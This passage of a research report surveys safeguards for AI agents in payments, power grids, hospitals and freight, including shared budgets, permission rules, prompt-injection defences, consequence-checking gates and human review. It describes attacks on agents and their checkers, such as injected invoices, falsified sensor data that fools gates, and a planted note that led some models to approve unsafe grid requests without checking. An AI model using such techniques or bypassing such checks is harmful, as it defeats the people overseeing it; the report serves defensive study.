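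The ratings are based on published documentation, not audits of working systems. Two of the authors rated the mechanisms independently and at first disagreed on nine of the 70 ratings. Surapani and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. Surveys like this can reflect a commercial interest, but the figure is consistent with the ratings.

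A third arrangement, in which agents at two companies work together without shared logins, rules or logs, gets a rating of "none" on all seven requirements. A freight broker and a carrier are in roughly this situation. A hospital or utility that runs one agent on its own systems has an easier job, and Surapani and colleagues suggest that it start with identity, enforcement and logs.

### A budget that sub-agents share

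The fourth requirement is the least developed. Shrinking tokens don't meet it, because AgentCap's rule b′ ≤ b compares each new token only with its parent. That rule alone would let an agent with 50 calls create three sub-agents with 50 calls each.

For money, the remedy is a single running total outside the agents. Let L be the limit for the whole task, S the amount already spent and R the amount reserved for payments in progress. A sub-agent may start a payment of amount a only if

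S + R + a ≤ L

Suppose a manager allows $1,000 for repairs, and three sub-agents each try to pay a bill of up to $450:

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task starts | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Sub-agent A reserves $450 | $0 | $450 | $550 |
| Sub-agent B reserves $450 | $0 | $900 | $100 |
| Sub-agent C requests $450 and the system refuses | $0 | $900 | $100 |
| A's bill comes to $430 | $430 | $450 | $120 |
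| B's payment gets no reply | $880 | $0 | $120 |

The system has to check the total and reserve the money in one step, or all three sub-agents could find $1,000 available at the same moment. It counts B's payment in full because the money may have left the account. *Agent libOS* (2026) uses this reserve-and-settle method for computing resources, and counts each use against the sub-agent and every agent above it. Without a reservation, a call can exceed the budget and the system can only block the next one, a weakness that *Agent Contracts* (2026) acknowledges in its own design.

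*Concordat* (2026) instead divides the budget, subtracting whatever a sub-agent receives from its parent's allowance so that no one can spend the same dollar twice. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by assigning one to a sub-agent. The developers fixed this in the next version, but it shows how a small programming error can undo a sound design.

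These budgets work only if every payment goes through the same ledger and, as *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) points out, the software attributes each action to the right entity. Three $90 purchases break a company's $250 daily limit even if three agents make them in separate sessions, but a ledger that resets with each session would not detect the breach. When a company's agent delegates to a supplier's agent, there may be no shared ledger.

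Information is even harder to limit, because it has no unit that software can add up. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that uses an agent's task to limit what it can infer by combining sources, which is the main reason for the low rating.

### Permissions that are harmless apart

Prohibiting particular combinations of actions is a partial answer. Muruaga's system records the types of action an agent takes in a session and blocks any that would complete a prohibited combination. For example, an agent that has read a confidential document can no longer send external email. Muruaga proves that the system blocks every such combination within a session, provided that the list of prohibited combinations is complete and the system admits calls one at a time. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who spreads the steps over several sessions.

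A blanket prohibition also blocks harmless emails. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a more precise method, which tracks where data came from. If an agent makes a file z′ from sources z₁ to z_k, and 𝓛 is the record of a file's origins, then

𝓛(z′) ⊇ 𝓛(z₁) ∪ … ∪ 𝓛(z_k)

The new file keeps the history of everything that went into it. A summary of a confidential contract would still count as derived from the contract, whatever the file is called, while an email about lunch could be sent.

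Parisel looks for dangerous combinations before any agent runs. The proposed standard, "least autonomy", extends least privilege from what an agent may do to what it could bring about through other agents. A reviewer draws a link from agent U to agent V if V reads something that U can write, or if the two can communicate, and if their permissions reach far enough apart in the organisation to matter. U's effective autonomy is then

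E(U) = the actions of U and of every agent that U can reach through these links

The inbox agent has no permission to pay anyone, but it can send requests to the finance sub-agent, so its effective autonomy would include every payment the sub-agent can make. A reviewer could notice this before the stranger wrote the message.

An organisation meets Parisel's standard if no agent's effective autonomy spans too much of the organisation, someone has explicitly approved every link, and no set of linked agents can bypass a required separation, such as the one between approving access and using it. The method is deliberately pessimistic because it treats any communication between two agents as influence in both directions. Its results depend on a threshold that the organisation chooses. In Parisel's worked example, a link between sensitive finance and engineering systems scores 0.219 and just meets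 the threshold, while a link within finance scores 0.055. With that threshold, the inbox agent's link might not count if both agents worked only on finance systems. Parisel illustrates the method on an invented company, so it is unknown how many false alarms it would raise in a real one.

### What tests of these systems found

Someone has to write the rules that these systems enforce. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give the job to a language model, which drafts rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A conventional program then compares the old rules P with the new rules P′. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows, a change takes effect automatically only if

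A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any change that would allow a new call needs approval. In AgentDojo, the simulated office and banking environment, only 6% of changes did.

With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% in AgentDojo and from 70.3% to 3.9% in a second benchmark. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. These figures assume a careless user who approves every request for more permissions. In AgentDojo, no attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion of them.

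*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its rules, that people make mistakes writing them, and that a hostile tool result could loosen them during a task. The approval step prevents that loosening only if the approver rejects the change.

CaMeL, described in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), avoids the problem by separating trusted instructions from untrusted data. One model reads only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. A program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the rules before each tool call. For the manager's request, the plan would be to read the messages, summarise them and return the result. The stranger's message could spoil the summary, but it couldn't add a payment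 to the plan.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all injection attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. But Shi and colleagues write that CaMeL reduces usefulness and requires developers to rebuild the agent. They have a competing system, but the need to rebuild follows from CaMeL's design.

The newer systems also have good results:

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Effect on usefulness |
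|---|---|---|
| Progent, with GPT-4o | 39.9% before, 1.0% after | About the same |
| AgentCap, with GPT-5.4 | None after | At most 4.18 percentage points from the unprotected agent under attack |
| Muruaga's system, data theft only | 75–100% before, 0% after | 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points lower, depending on the setting |

All three rows include AgentDojo, but they aren't a ranking. Muruaga inserted the harmful call directly, as if an attacker already controlled the model, which explains the high starting rates. This tests the permissions harder and is more informative, because the result doesn't depend on whether a malicious message changes the model's behavior. Muruaga's system was less effective against other kinds of harm. Destructive actions fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each condition only once, and they wrote their rules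 for tools they already knew, whereas a hospital would have to write rules for requests that nobody has made yet.

The best evidence from real infrastructure is Microsoft's deployment, which went eight months without an unauthorized change. Malik and colleagues also report that the system wrongly refused only 0.3% of legitimate operations. At about 450 agent operations a day, that would be one or two mistaken refusals. A check took 3.2 milliseconds on average, so speed was no obstacle.

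The agents had little chance to make a dangerous change, however. They could write to monitoring and office systems, but not to the core platform or to network devices. If an agent found a fault there, it could only recommend a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers had written and tested. The playbook made the change with its own limited permissions. The clean record is therefore better evidence for keeping agents away from critical controls than for giving them narrow access to those controls. The arrangement also limits agents to repairs someone has already thought of, and a good playbook can still do harm if it runs at the wrong moment.

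### Where narrow permissions run out

For some tasks, nobody can know which tools an agent needs until it has started work. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in a colleague's email. The agent has to read the email to find out what the tasks are, and an attacker's instructions would arrive in the same way. Ibrahim and Li consider it infeasible to list every action an agent may need to take, and would instead limit the resources it can reach, for example by letting it edit proposals but not budgets.

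Checks on the source of data have the same problem. AgentCap refuses a payment if the recipient's details come only from untrusted text. This would block the stranger's invoice, but it would also block the first payment to a genuine new supplier until someone added the supplier to a trusted list. In the digoxin case, a rule against taking doses from outside letters would have prevented the overdose, but the agent's job was to update the medication list from such a letter, and the rule would have prevented that too.

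Progent also does not cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as a false claim that makes an agent prefer one seller's product. It would therefore allow the purchase of the café owner's $560 grinder.

Rules need upkeep as well. At Microsoft, the median time to change the rules fell from 5.3 days to 0.8 after the work moved from a central team to the teams responsible for each tool, and conflicts between rules fell from 8.2 to 1.4 a month. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement assumes each team has enough security expertise. A small hospital or utility may have no such team and would then depend on its suppliers to write and update the rules.

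Many older industrial controllers obey any correctly formatted command that reaches them over the network, and they can't check a token's signature or expiry time. A utility can put a gateway in front of such a controller to check tokens. Microsoft similarly lets agents read from its network devices only through an intermediary, and even human operators need emergency access to connect directly. The gateway doesn't protect the controller if the agent can bypass it through a maintenance laptop or a supplier's remote connection, so the utility has to find and close those routes first.

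## Can an action's consequences be checked before it runs?

A gateway that checked tokens would not have protected the city whose agent opened the wrong line, because the agent had permission to operate those breakers. A person or program would have had to work out, before the command ran, that it would overload the last remaining line.

A consequence check does that calculation before the command reaches the equipment:

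1. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, such as "open line 2".
2. A conventional program takes the latest data and calculates the state that the action would produce.
3. The program compares that state with limits that engineers have set.
4. If the state is within every limit, the program releases the command. Otherwise it refuses, and a person or a backup system takes over.

The model has no credential for the equipment, so it can't skip the check. The checking program always gives the same answer for the same proposal and data. It doesn't read the work order, so hostile wording there doesn't affect the calculation.

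### Interlocks and the Simplex architecture

The idea is older than AI. In the 1850s, British railways began to connect the levers that work signals to those that move the track. This is called interlocking, which Network Rail's *Interlocking* (2016) defines as preventing "the accidental setting up of conflicting routes". A tired signalman can still pull the wrong lever, but the mechanism blocks some combinations of levers.

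The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, is the standard example of what happens without a safeguard independent of the software. An earlier model had protective circuits that worked independently of its software. The Therac-25 relied more heavily on software, and programming errors led to overdoses that killed or severely injured patients. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a circuit the manufacturer added afterwards, which detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after one pulse, whatever the software has commanded.

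An interlock can block a few known combinations, but a factory or an aircraft has too many possible states to list. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a more general design called Simplex, which lets a factory install new control software without trusting it. The paper divides a plant's states into operational states, "mishap" states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. The safety margin is the shortest distance from normal operation to a mishap.

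*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the three main parts of a Simplex system: a primary controller that performs well but that nobody has fully verified, a backup controller that can keep the plant safe, and a monitor that switches to the backup when the plant gets too close to a limit. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The 777's main flight software is complex, but it should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler controller, based on the older 747, could handle.

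Engineers often can't determine whether a complex controller's command is correct. Sha points out that they don't need to, as long as they can determine that the resulting state will still be within the safety margin. The unverified part of the system can even be a person. In one of Sha's examples, a surgical patient presses a button for more morphine, and the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses it. A language model can also be the unverified part.

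Many proposed checks for AI agents, however, lack the backup controller and simply refuse actions that fail. Refusing is usually fine when the grid is stable. But after the lightning strike, the city was one failure away from a blackout, and refusing every proposal would have left it there. *From Detection to Action* (2026), a design for industrial plants, sets a time limit for this reason. If the agents don't produce a plan that passes simulation and rule checks in time, the plant's safety system takes control.

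### How TwinGridShield decides

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, applies a consequence check to an agent on a transmission grid. Let x be the current state of the grid, a the proposed action, f̂(x, a) the predicted state and S the set of safe states. The release rule is

G(x, a) = 1[a is well formed] · 1[f̂(x, a) ∈ S]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so the program releases the command only if both are true. The first test rejects commands with missing fields, impossible numbers or equipment that doesn't exist. For the second, the program calculates the new power flows on a copy of the grid. The predicted state is safe if it meets four conditions:

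- The grid stays in one piece, and the calculation has a solution.
- No line carries more than its rating.
- Every generator stays within its limits.
- Any deliberate power cuts stay within a set amount, with a separate limit for critical customers.

If the state violates any of these limits, the program blocks the command and sends a list of those it violates to an operator or a separately certified controller.

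Rafy tested the program on a standard model network with 14 nodes, five generators and 20 lines. Half of the 1,000 trials simulated an attack on the agent. Four arrangements received the same proposals.

| Check before release | Unsafe commands released in 500 attacked trials |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Format only | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

The format check made no difference because every unsafe command was well formed. The text filter stopped attacks with obvious wording and missed the disguised ones. TwinGridShield also blocked 40 unsafe proposals in the trials without an attack, where there was no attack text for a filter to detect. It made 95% of its decisions in under half a millisecond, but checks would take longer on a real grid, which has thousands of nodes.

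### Why the zero is weak evidence

A random program, not a language model, proposed the actions in this test. Rafy set it to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time under attack, so the figure of 421 reflects that setting and doesn't measure how often an attacker could fool a real agent. This is a reasonable way to test a gate, because a gate should stop an unsafe command wherever it came from.

Rafy acknowledges a bigger problem with the zero, which is that the same calculation, using the same data and limits, both labelled each command safe or unsafe and decided whether to release it. Any program without bugs would have scored zero. The result is worth having because it confirms that the program follows its own rule, but that rule could still be wrong about a real grid.

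In a second, more informative experiment, Rafy changed the simulated grid but left the gate's data as it was, so the two no longer matched. The table gives the share of unsafe commands that the gate released.

| Size of the error | Wrong load measurements | Overstated line ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Load errors do less damage than overstated line ratings, because some are too high and others too low and they partly cancel out, whereas every overstated rating makes a line look safer than it is. Suppose the records list a limit of 500 MW for each of the city's three lines, but each can carry only 400 MW. If the agent opens one on a calm day, the other two carry 450 MW each. The gate approves the command because 450 MW is below the recorded limit, and both lines overload.

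A utility could enter lower ratings to be safe, but the gate would then refuse more commands that would have done no harm.

The calculation also leaves out voltage, the rapid swings that follow a switching operation, cascading failures and sequences of commands. The four conditions don't include the N-1 criterion, so even with correct ratings, the gate would let an agent open line 2 on a calm day. Losing either remaining line would then black out the city. A utility could fix this by adding the N-1 test to the rule, which takes more computing but no new theory.

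### When the agent and the checker share false data

The rating errors in Rafy's experiment were accidental. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, considers deliberate falsification of the data. An agent and its gate usually rely on the same measurements and records. If these are false, the agent proposes a dangerous action and the gate approves it for the same reason. This shared-evidence failure, as Xia calls it, is a form of the common-cause failure described earlier. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly warns that duplicate computers remain vulnerable to faults they share.

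Xia simulated a local distribution network with 26 solar installations. Solar power raises the local voltage, so the operator caps how much each site may export, and an agent can request a higher cap. A request is unsafe if granting it would push the voltage above 105% of normal anywhere in the network. The test included 1,654 requests, made under normal conditions, with false data or with faulty records. A separate simulation, which the gates had no access to, determined the actual outcome of each request, so this test avoids the circularity in Rafy's test.

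In the main attack, an intruder controls the vendor cloud that passes on the solar sites' measurements. The intruder changes the measurements slightly, typically altering voltage readings by at most about half a percent, in a pattern that the operator's tests for bad data rarely detect. A conventional gate with those tests approved 95% of the unsafe requests under attack, but would have refused 99% of them without it.

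Widening the safety margin worked poorly. With a margin of 0.5%, the gate still approved 71% of the unsafe requests, and it refused 51% of the safe ones when there was no attack. With a margin of 1%, it refused every safe request.

Xia's alternative takes readings from four smart meters that the intruder can't alter. Let y_j be the reading at meter j and Δv̂_j the rise that the simulation predicts there. The gate approves only if

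y_j + Δv̂_j ≤ V_max at every meter it reads

Here is how the two gates might treat the same request on a 120-volt supply with a 126-volt limit. The numbers are invented.

| | Conventional gate | Gate with independent meters |
|---|---|---|
| Present voltage | 124.6 V, from falsified data | 125.3 V, from the meter |
| Predicted rise | 1.2 V | 1.2 V |
| Voltage afterwards | 125.8 V | 126.5 V |
| Decision | Approve | Refuse |

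If the request passes, the gate grants a quarter or a half of it as a trial and compares the actual voltage change with the predicted one. The gate approved 3.1% of the unsafe requests under the main attack.

But the meter check refused 22% of the safe requests when there was no attack, compared with 3% for the conventional gate. Xia had set every safe request within 1% of the limit, where a small meter error can change the result. Further from the limit, the meter check almost never refuses, so an operator could reserve it for close cases. Reading the meters takes minutes, however, so the method can't be used in an emergency.

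How the gate uses the readings also matters. Xia fed the same four readings into the program that estimates the state of the whole network. With both methods set to refuse safe requests at a similar rate, the gate approved 32% of unsafe requests when it used the program's estimate and 8% when it compared the readings directly. The program blends all its measurements, and the false ones pulled its estimate most of the way back toward the false values.

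### Attacks designed for the new gate

When Xia tested the first version of the new gate against attacks designed to defeat it, the gate approved 87% of unsafe requests. The meters gave the true voltage, but the simulation still used the solar sites' own reports to calculate how much more power they could produce. The intruder falsely reported that the sites were already near full output, which made the predicted voltage rise almost disappear.

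Xia fixed this by calculating the rise from the operator's own caps. Attacks designed against the improved gate succeeded in 20% of cases, compared with 78% for attacks designed against the estimating program with the same meters. The 20% is a better guide than the 3.1% to how the gate would perform against a skilled intruder, although it comes from a fixed pool of 18 attacks per case. But most of the approved requests exceeded the limit only slightly. Of the requests that would have exceeded it by more than half a percent, 1.7% were approved.

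Ordinary mistakes in the records were harder to handle. Electricity reaches a neighbourhood on three conductors, called phases, and utilities often record the wrong phase for a customer. When the records contained this error, the conventional gate approved 42% of the unsafe requests and the new one approved 12%. The smart meters helped less because their phase labels came from the same faulty records.

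### Agents that can choose to check

Xia also replaced the scripted requests with three Claude models that had the option of reading the independent meters. The models were more sceptical than Xia had expected. They read the meters in at least 89% of episodes, and none of the 174 unsafe requests in the two basic attacks ended in a violation.

When the data included a note that verification was not required, Haiku 5.5 approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading meters in the wrong places. Opus 5.5 was unaffected. Wrong phase labels led to five more violations. When Xia applied the gate to the same decisions, the gate stopped seven of the eight violations.

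In a further experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate as a tool. Haiku did so in 93% of episodes and Sonnet in all of them. Making the call compulsory didn't reduce their violations, because the gate had wrongly approved nearly all of the violating requests. For a simple script that never called the gate, the requirement cut violations from 72 to zero but also stopped the script from releasing any power.

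A compulsory gate therefore mainly protects against an agent that skips the check, since a utility can't know in advance which model, or which sentence in a document, will cause an agent to skip it. In these tests, the gate reduced the safe power that the two models released by only two to five percentage points, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

### Doses and drug interactions

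Hospitals already have a rough equivalent in alerts that check drug orders against a database of maximum doses, allergies and dangerous combinations, but the alerts don't predict how the patient's condition will change.

Automated checks on medication orders catch more unsafe orders when all their alerts are on than they do in hospital use. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) tested a widely used drug database, Medi-Span, with all its alerts on. It scored 94% on a test of unsafe orders, while hospitals using the same database averaged 66% in 2018. The database detected all the orders that could kill a patient, and the hospitals detected 81% of them on average. These results are old, and some of the researchers work for the database's maker, which has an interest in blaming the settings. But the paper also cites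 a preliminary study of the 2024 test, in which 16 hospitals in one group with the same software scored from 26% to 89%.

Hospitals switch alerts off because staff who see too many start to ignore them. Even when alerts are on, warnings about drugs that harm a fetus can't work if the record doesn't show that the patient is pregnant.

Some hospitals use a hard stop, which blocks a dangerous order instead of warning about it. Vincristine, a cancer drug, can be fatal if injected into the spine, so their ordering software offers only the intravenous route. An agent using that software couldn't order a spinal injection, however good its reasons looked. An alert gives less protection. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* describes how modern pumps warn staff about doses outside set limits. But in one reported case, a nurse who received an alert programmed the pump by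 hand, and the patient got a blood thinner at six times the intended rate.

Checks that rely on the same evidence can also fail together in hospitals where no AI is involved. *Update on Medication Errors Associated with Incorrect Patient Weights* (Bailey, Gaunt and Grissinger, 2016) analysed 1,291 reports from Pennsylvania. About three-quarters of the errors reached the patient, and 11 caused harm. In one case, a doctor entered a weight of 160 pounds as 160 kilograms. The pharmacy prepared a clot-dissolving drug for that weight, the nurses verified the dose against the same number, and the patient bled severely. The doctor, pharmacy and nurses all agreed on the dose, but none of them had checked the weight against a separate source.

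The remedy, as with Xia's meters, is to check against independent evidence. *A Weighty Mistake* (Bokser, 2013) describes a toddler who received double doses of an antibiotic because a nurse had entered her weight as 25 kilograms instead of 25 pounds. A comparison with a growth chart would have exposed the error, since 98% of girls that age weigh less than 12.9 kilograms. One hospital described in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Lessons from Event Reports* added an alert for weights that differ sharply from a patient's earlier ones. In the digoxin case, the spring blood test was independent evidence because the outdated referral letter could not affect it.

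### Balances, holds and carriers

For a bank balance, the prediction is simple subtraction. The Federal Reserve Banks can monitor payments on two of their services, Fedwire and FedNow, and reject any that would overdraw a bank's account beyond its permitted credit. If B is the balance, C the available credit and a the payment, the rule is

a ≤ B + C

The Federal Reserve's *Payment System Risk* adds that a rejection gives the sending bank a chance to verify that the payment was authorized. But banks can opt out, and the rule protects a bank's account at the Federal Reserve, not its customers' accounts. A company that wanted to protect its wage payments would need a similar rule of its own.

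Subtracting a payment from the payer's balance shows exactly how much will be left, but not whether a supplier's "new" bank account belongs to a thief. It can help to hold the first payment to a new account until an employee has called the supplier on a number recorded before the change. The hold doesn't help if the employee confirms the account by replying to the email that announced it.

Freight brokers have the same problem when they receive a pick-up change from a carrier's email account, because a thief who controls the account can also confirm the change. Similarly, in Xia's tests, a gate that requested new readings through the compromised vendor cloud still approved 94% of unsafe requests.

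Other freight decisions do allow a calculation, such as whether a delivery fits within the driver's legal hours.

### Where no reliable model exists

Sha and colleagues assume that engineers can observe and control the plant's state. That assumption holds to very different degrees across the four sectors.

| Sector | What software can calculate | What it cannot reliably predict |
|---|---|---|
| Power grids | Line flows and voltages after a command | Some cascades, and effects of equipment missing from the records |
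| Hospitals | Whether a dose is within limits for the recorded weight and kidney function | How this patient will respond |
| Freight | Driving time, appointments and capacity | Whether the driver will deliver the goods |
| Payments | The balance and total spending | Whether the payee is honest or the purchase sensible |

Even without a physical model, software can sometimes track what an agent has used up. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) does this with a Petri net, a diagram in which actions consume and produce markers. If each payment consumes one approval, the program refuses a repeated payment because no approval is left. The first payment would still go through, even to the wrong company. The paper also points out that an agent receives a refusal as an error and may try again, so the check has to withstand repeated attempts.

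A crude model of consequences would have been enough to prevent some accidents. At PocketOS, a rule against deleting data without a recent copy stored elsewhere would have stopped the deletion, with no need to predict how it would affect the rental firms.

Messages are the hardest actions to check in advance. If an agent tells a patient that chest pain can wait until Monday, the harm depends on what is causing the pain and whether the patient believes the message. No program can calculate that harm from the message and the patient's record. A hospital can restrict the agent to approved messages, or have a nurse read each message before it goes out.

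## Can a human or a second model catch the harmful action in time?

A nurse who reads an agent's messages before patients get them can stop the one that tells someone with chest pain to wait until Monday. But if the agent writes 300 messages a shift, the nurse may soon approve them at a glance. Approval by a person is a real safeguard only under five conditions:

- Time: the action can wait until the reviewer has finished.
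- Information: the reviewer can see what the action would do and what it is based on.
- Competence: the reviewer knows enough to recognise a harmful action.
- Authority: the reviewer can refuse without a manager's consent or a penalty for causing delay.
- Few requests: the reviewer has enough attention for each one.

Many approval screens don't give users enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, showing a command but not its effect on the files. A hospital prompt that reads only "update medication order" would have the same fault. "Double the digoxin dose, based on a letter from an outside clinic" would give the doctor a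 reason to look up the last blood test.

### How long an action can wait

The time available depends more on the action than on the sector. These are rough estimates:

| Sector | Urgent action | Routine action |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Instant payment at a checkout: seconds | Supplier's invoice: days |
| Power grids | Relieving an overloaded line: minutes | Approving next week's maintenance: hours or days |
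| Hospitals | Drug in an emergency: seconds or minutes | Repeat prescription: a day or more |
| Freight | Release code for a driver at the gate: minutes | Tomorrow's pick-up: hours |

Human approval suits routine actions. For urgent ones, people mostly have to decide beforehand, by setting limits that software can enforce. An organisation can also delay some urgent actions to leave time for approval, for instance by holding the first payment to any new account until the next day.

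### Overridden drug alerts

Hospitals have decades of experience with prompts that people click through. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may be dangerous together, the ordering software shows an alert, which the doctor can accept or override. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated an override rate of 79.8%, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. A smaller review of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), estimated 90%. At the large teaching hospital in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, doctors overrode even most "very severe" alerts, 88.2% of 38,409 between 2019 and 2021.

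Many of these overrides were correct. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of US primary care practices from 2009 to 2011, reviewers judged 68.2% of 496 overrides appropriate, although they had sampled the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies, so the override rate alone is a poor measure of danger.

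Part of the problem is that many alerts are irrelevant. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, only 7.3% of 382 alerts from 2019 and 2020 were clinically relevant, though the drugs were chosen because doctors often override their alerts. When almost every alert is a false alarm, doctors sensibly get into the habit of overriding them and may override one that matters.

The habit of overriding alerts probably carries over to agents, because an approval prompt also interrupts work and can be dismissed with a click. But the percentages don't apply to agents, because a doctor who overrides an alert is sticking to their own decision about a patient they know, while someone who approves an agent's action may know little about how the agent chose it.

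### Trusting a wrong suggestion

People also make mistakes when they have few cases and plenty of time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. Doctors who got unaltered suggestions averaged 84.9%, while those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%.

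Experience only partly protects human reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

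These tasks resemble approving an agent's draft more closely than drug alerts do, because the person is judging a machine's proposal. But the planted errors were far more frequent than errors should be in a working product, so the results measure how people respond to a wrong suggestion, not how often they will get one.

The bias gets worse when errors are harder to correct. In an experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra effort. On most approval screens, approving takes one click, while fixing the draft may take five minutes.

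### How people answer agents' requests

The largest body of data on agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how well users catch harmful requests, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if only 1% were harmful.

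Anthropic ran a more informative experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request partway through a programming session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A second AI model that reviewed the same commands blocked 89% of them.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making the model's review the default. The testers had no systems of their own at risk, and an engineer controlling a live system would presumably be more careful. The decline within a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had equally little at stake throughout.

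People did better in a shorter task with plain descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 US residents from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a scripted, simulated day. Sessions took about 11 minutes on average. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

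Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. This might have spared them most of the requests, but they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, and their rate of blocking excessive actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that reviewed everything.

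Reviewers often don't know that they have missed something. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers an agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The code passed the basic checks, but participants were warned in the instructions that those checks were incomplete. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they didn't.

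In that study, beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so a hospital should choose a reviewer who knows medicine over one who knows the agent.

A clearer display may not solve the problem either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

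### Five hundred approvals a day

Suppose an agent requests 500 approvals a day, 1% of the actions are harmful, and the reviewer catches 80% of those. The number of harmful actions that get through each day is

500 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.80) = 1

That is 365 a year, and this reviewer does much better than the people in most of these experiments. In an eight-hour shift without breaks, the reviewer has 58 seconds for each request.

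Now suppose that software sends only the riskiest 20 requests to the reviewer, who has 24 minutes for each. Let s be the share of harmful actions that the software includes in the 20, and c the share of those that the reviewer catches. With five harmful actions a day, the number that get through is

5 × (1 − s · c)

The table assumes that the extra time raises the reviewer's catch rate to 95%.

| What the person reviews | s | c | Harmful actions that get through each day |
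|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 100% | 80% | 1 |
| All 500, as carelessly as Anthropic's testers | 100% | 13.6% | 4.3 |
| 20, with perfect sorting | 100% | 95% | 0.25 |
| 20, when the sorting finds three of the five | 60% | 95% | 2.15 |
| 20 chosen at random | 4% | 95% | 4.8 |

Sorting therefore beats the reviewer who catches 80% of harmful actions only if it finds more than about 84% of them. If the alternative is a tired person who catches 13.6%, even mediocre sorting is a large improvement.

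The calculation assumes that harmful actions look risky beforehand. Software can easily pick out large sums, new payees and deletions. It would probably miss the digoxin order and the thief's email about a broken-down truck, because both looked routine. Reviewers can only find out what the software misses by checking some of the other 480 requests. If two of those were harmful each day, a random daily sample of 20 would include one about every 12 days.

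A randomised trial supports directing a reviewer's attention. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it wrong. Doctors who also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, averaged from the verdicts of three different models, scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

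### Six models that judged clinical actions

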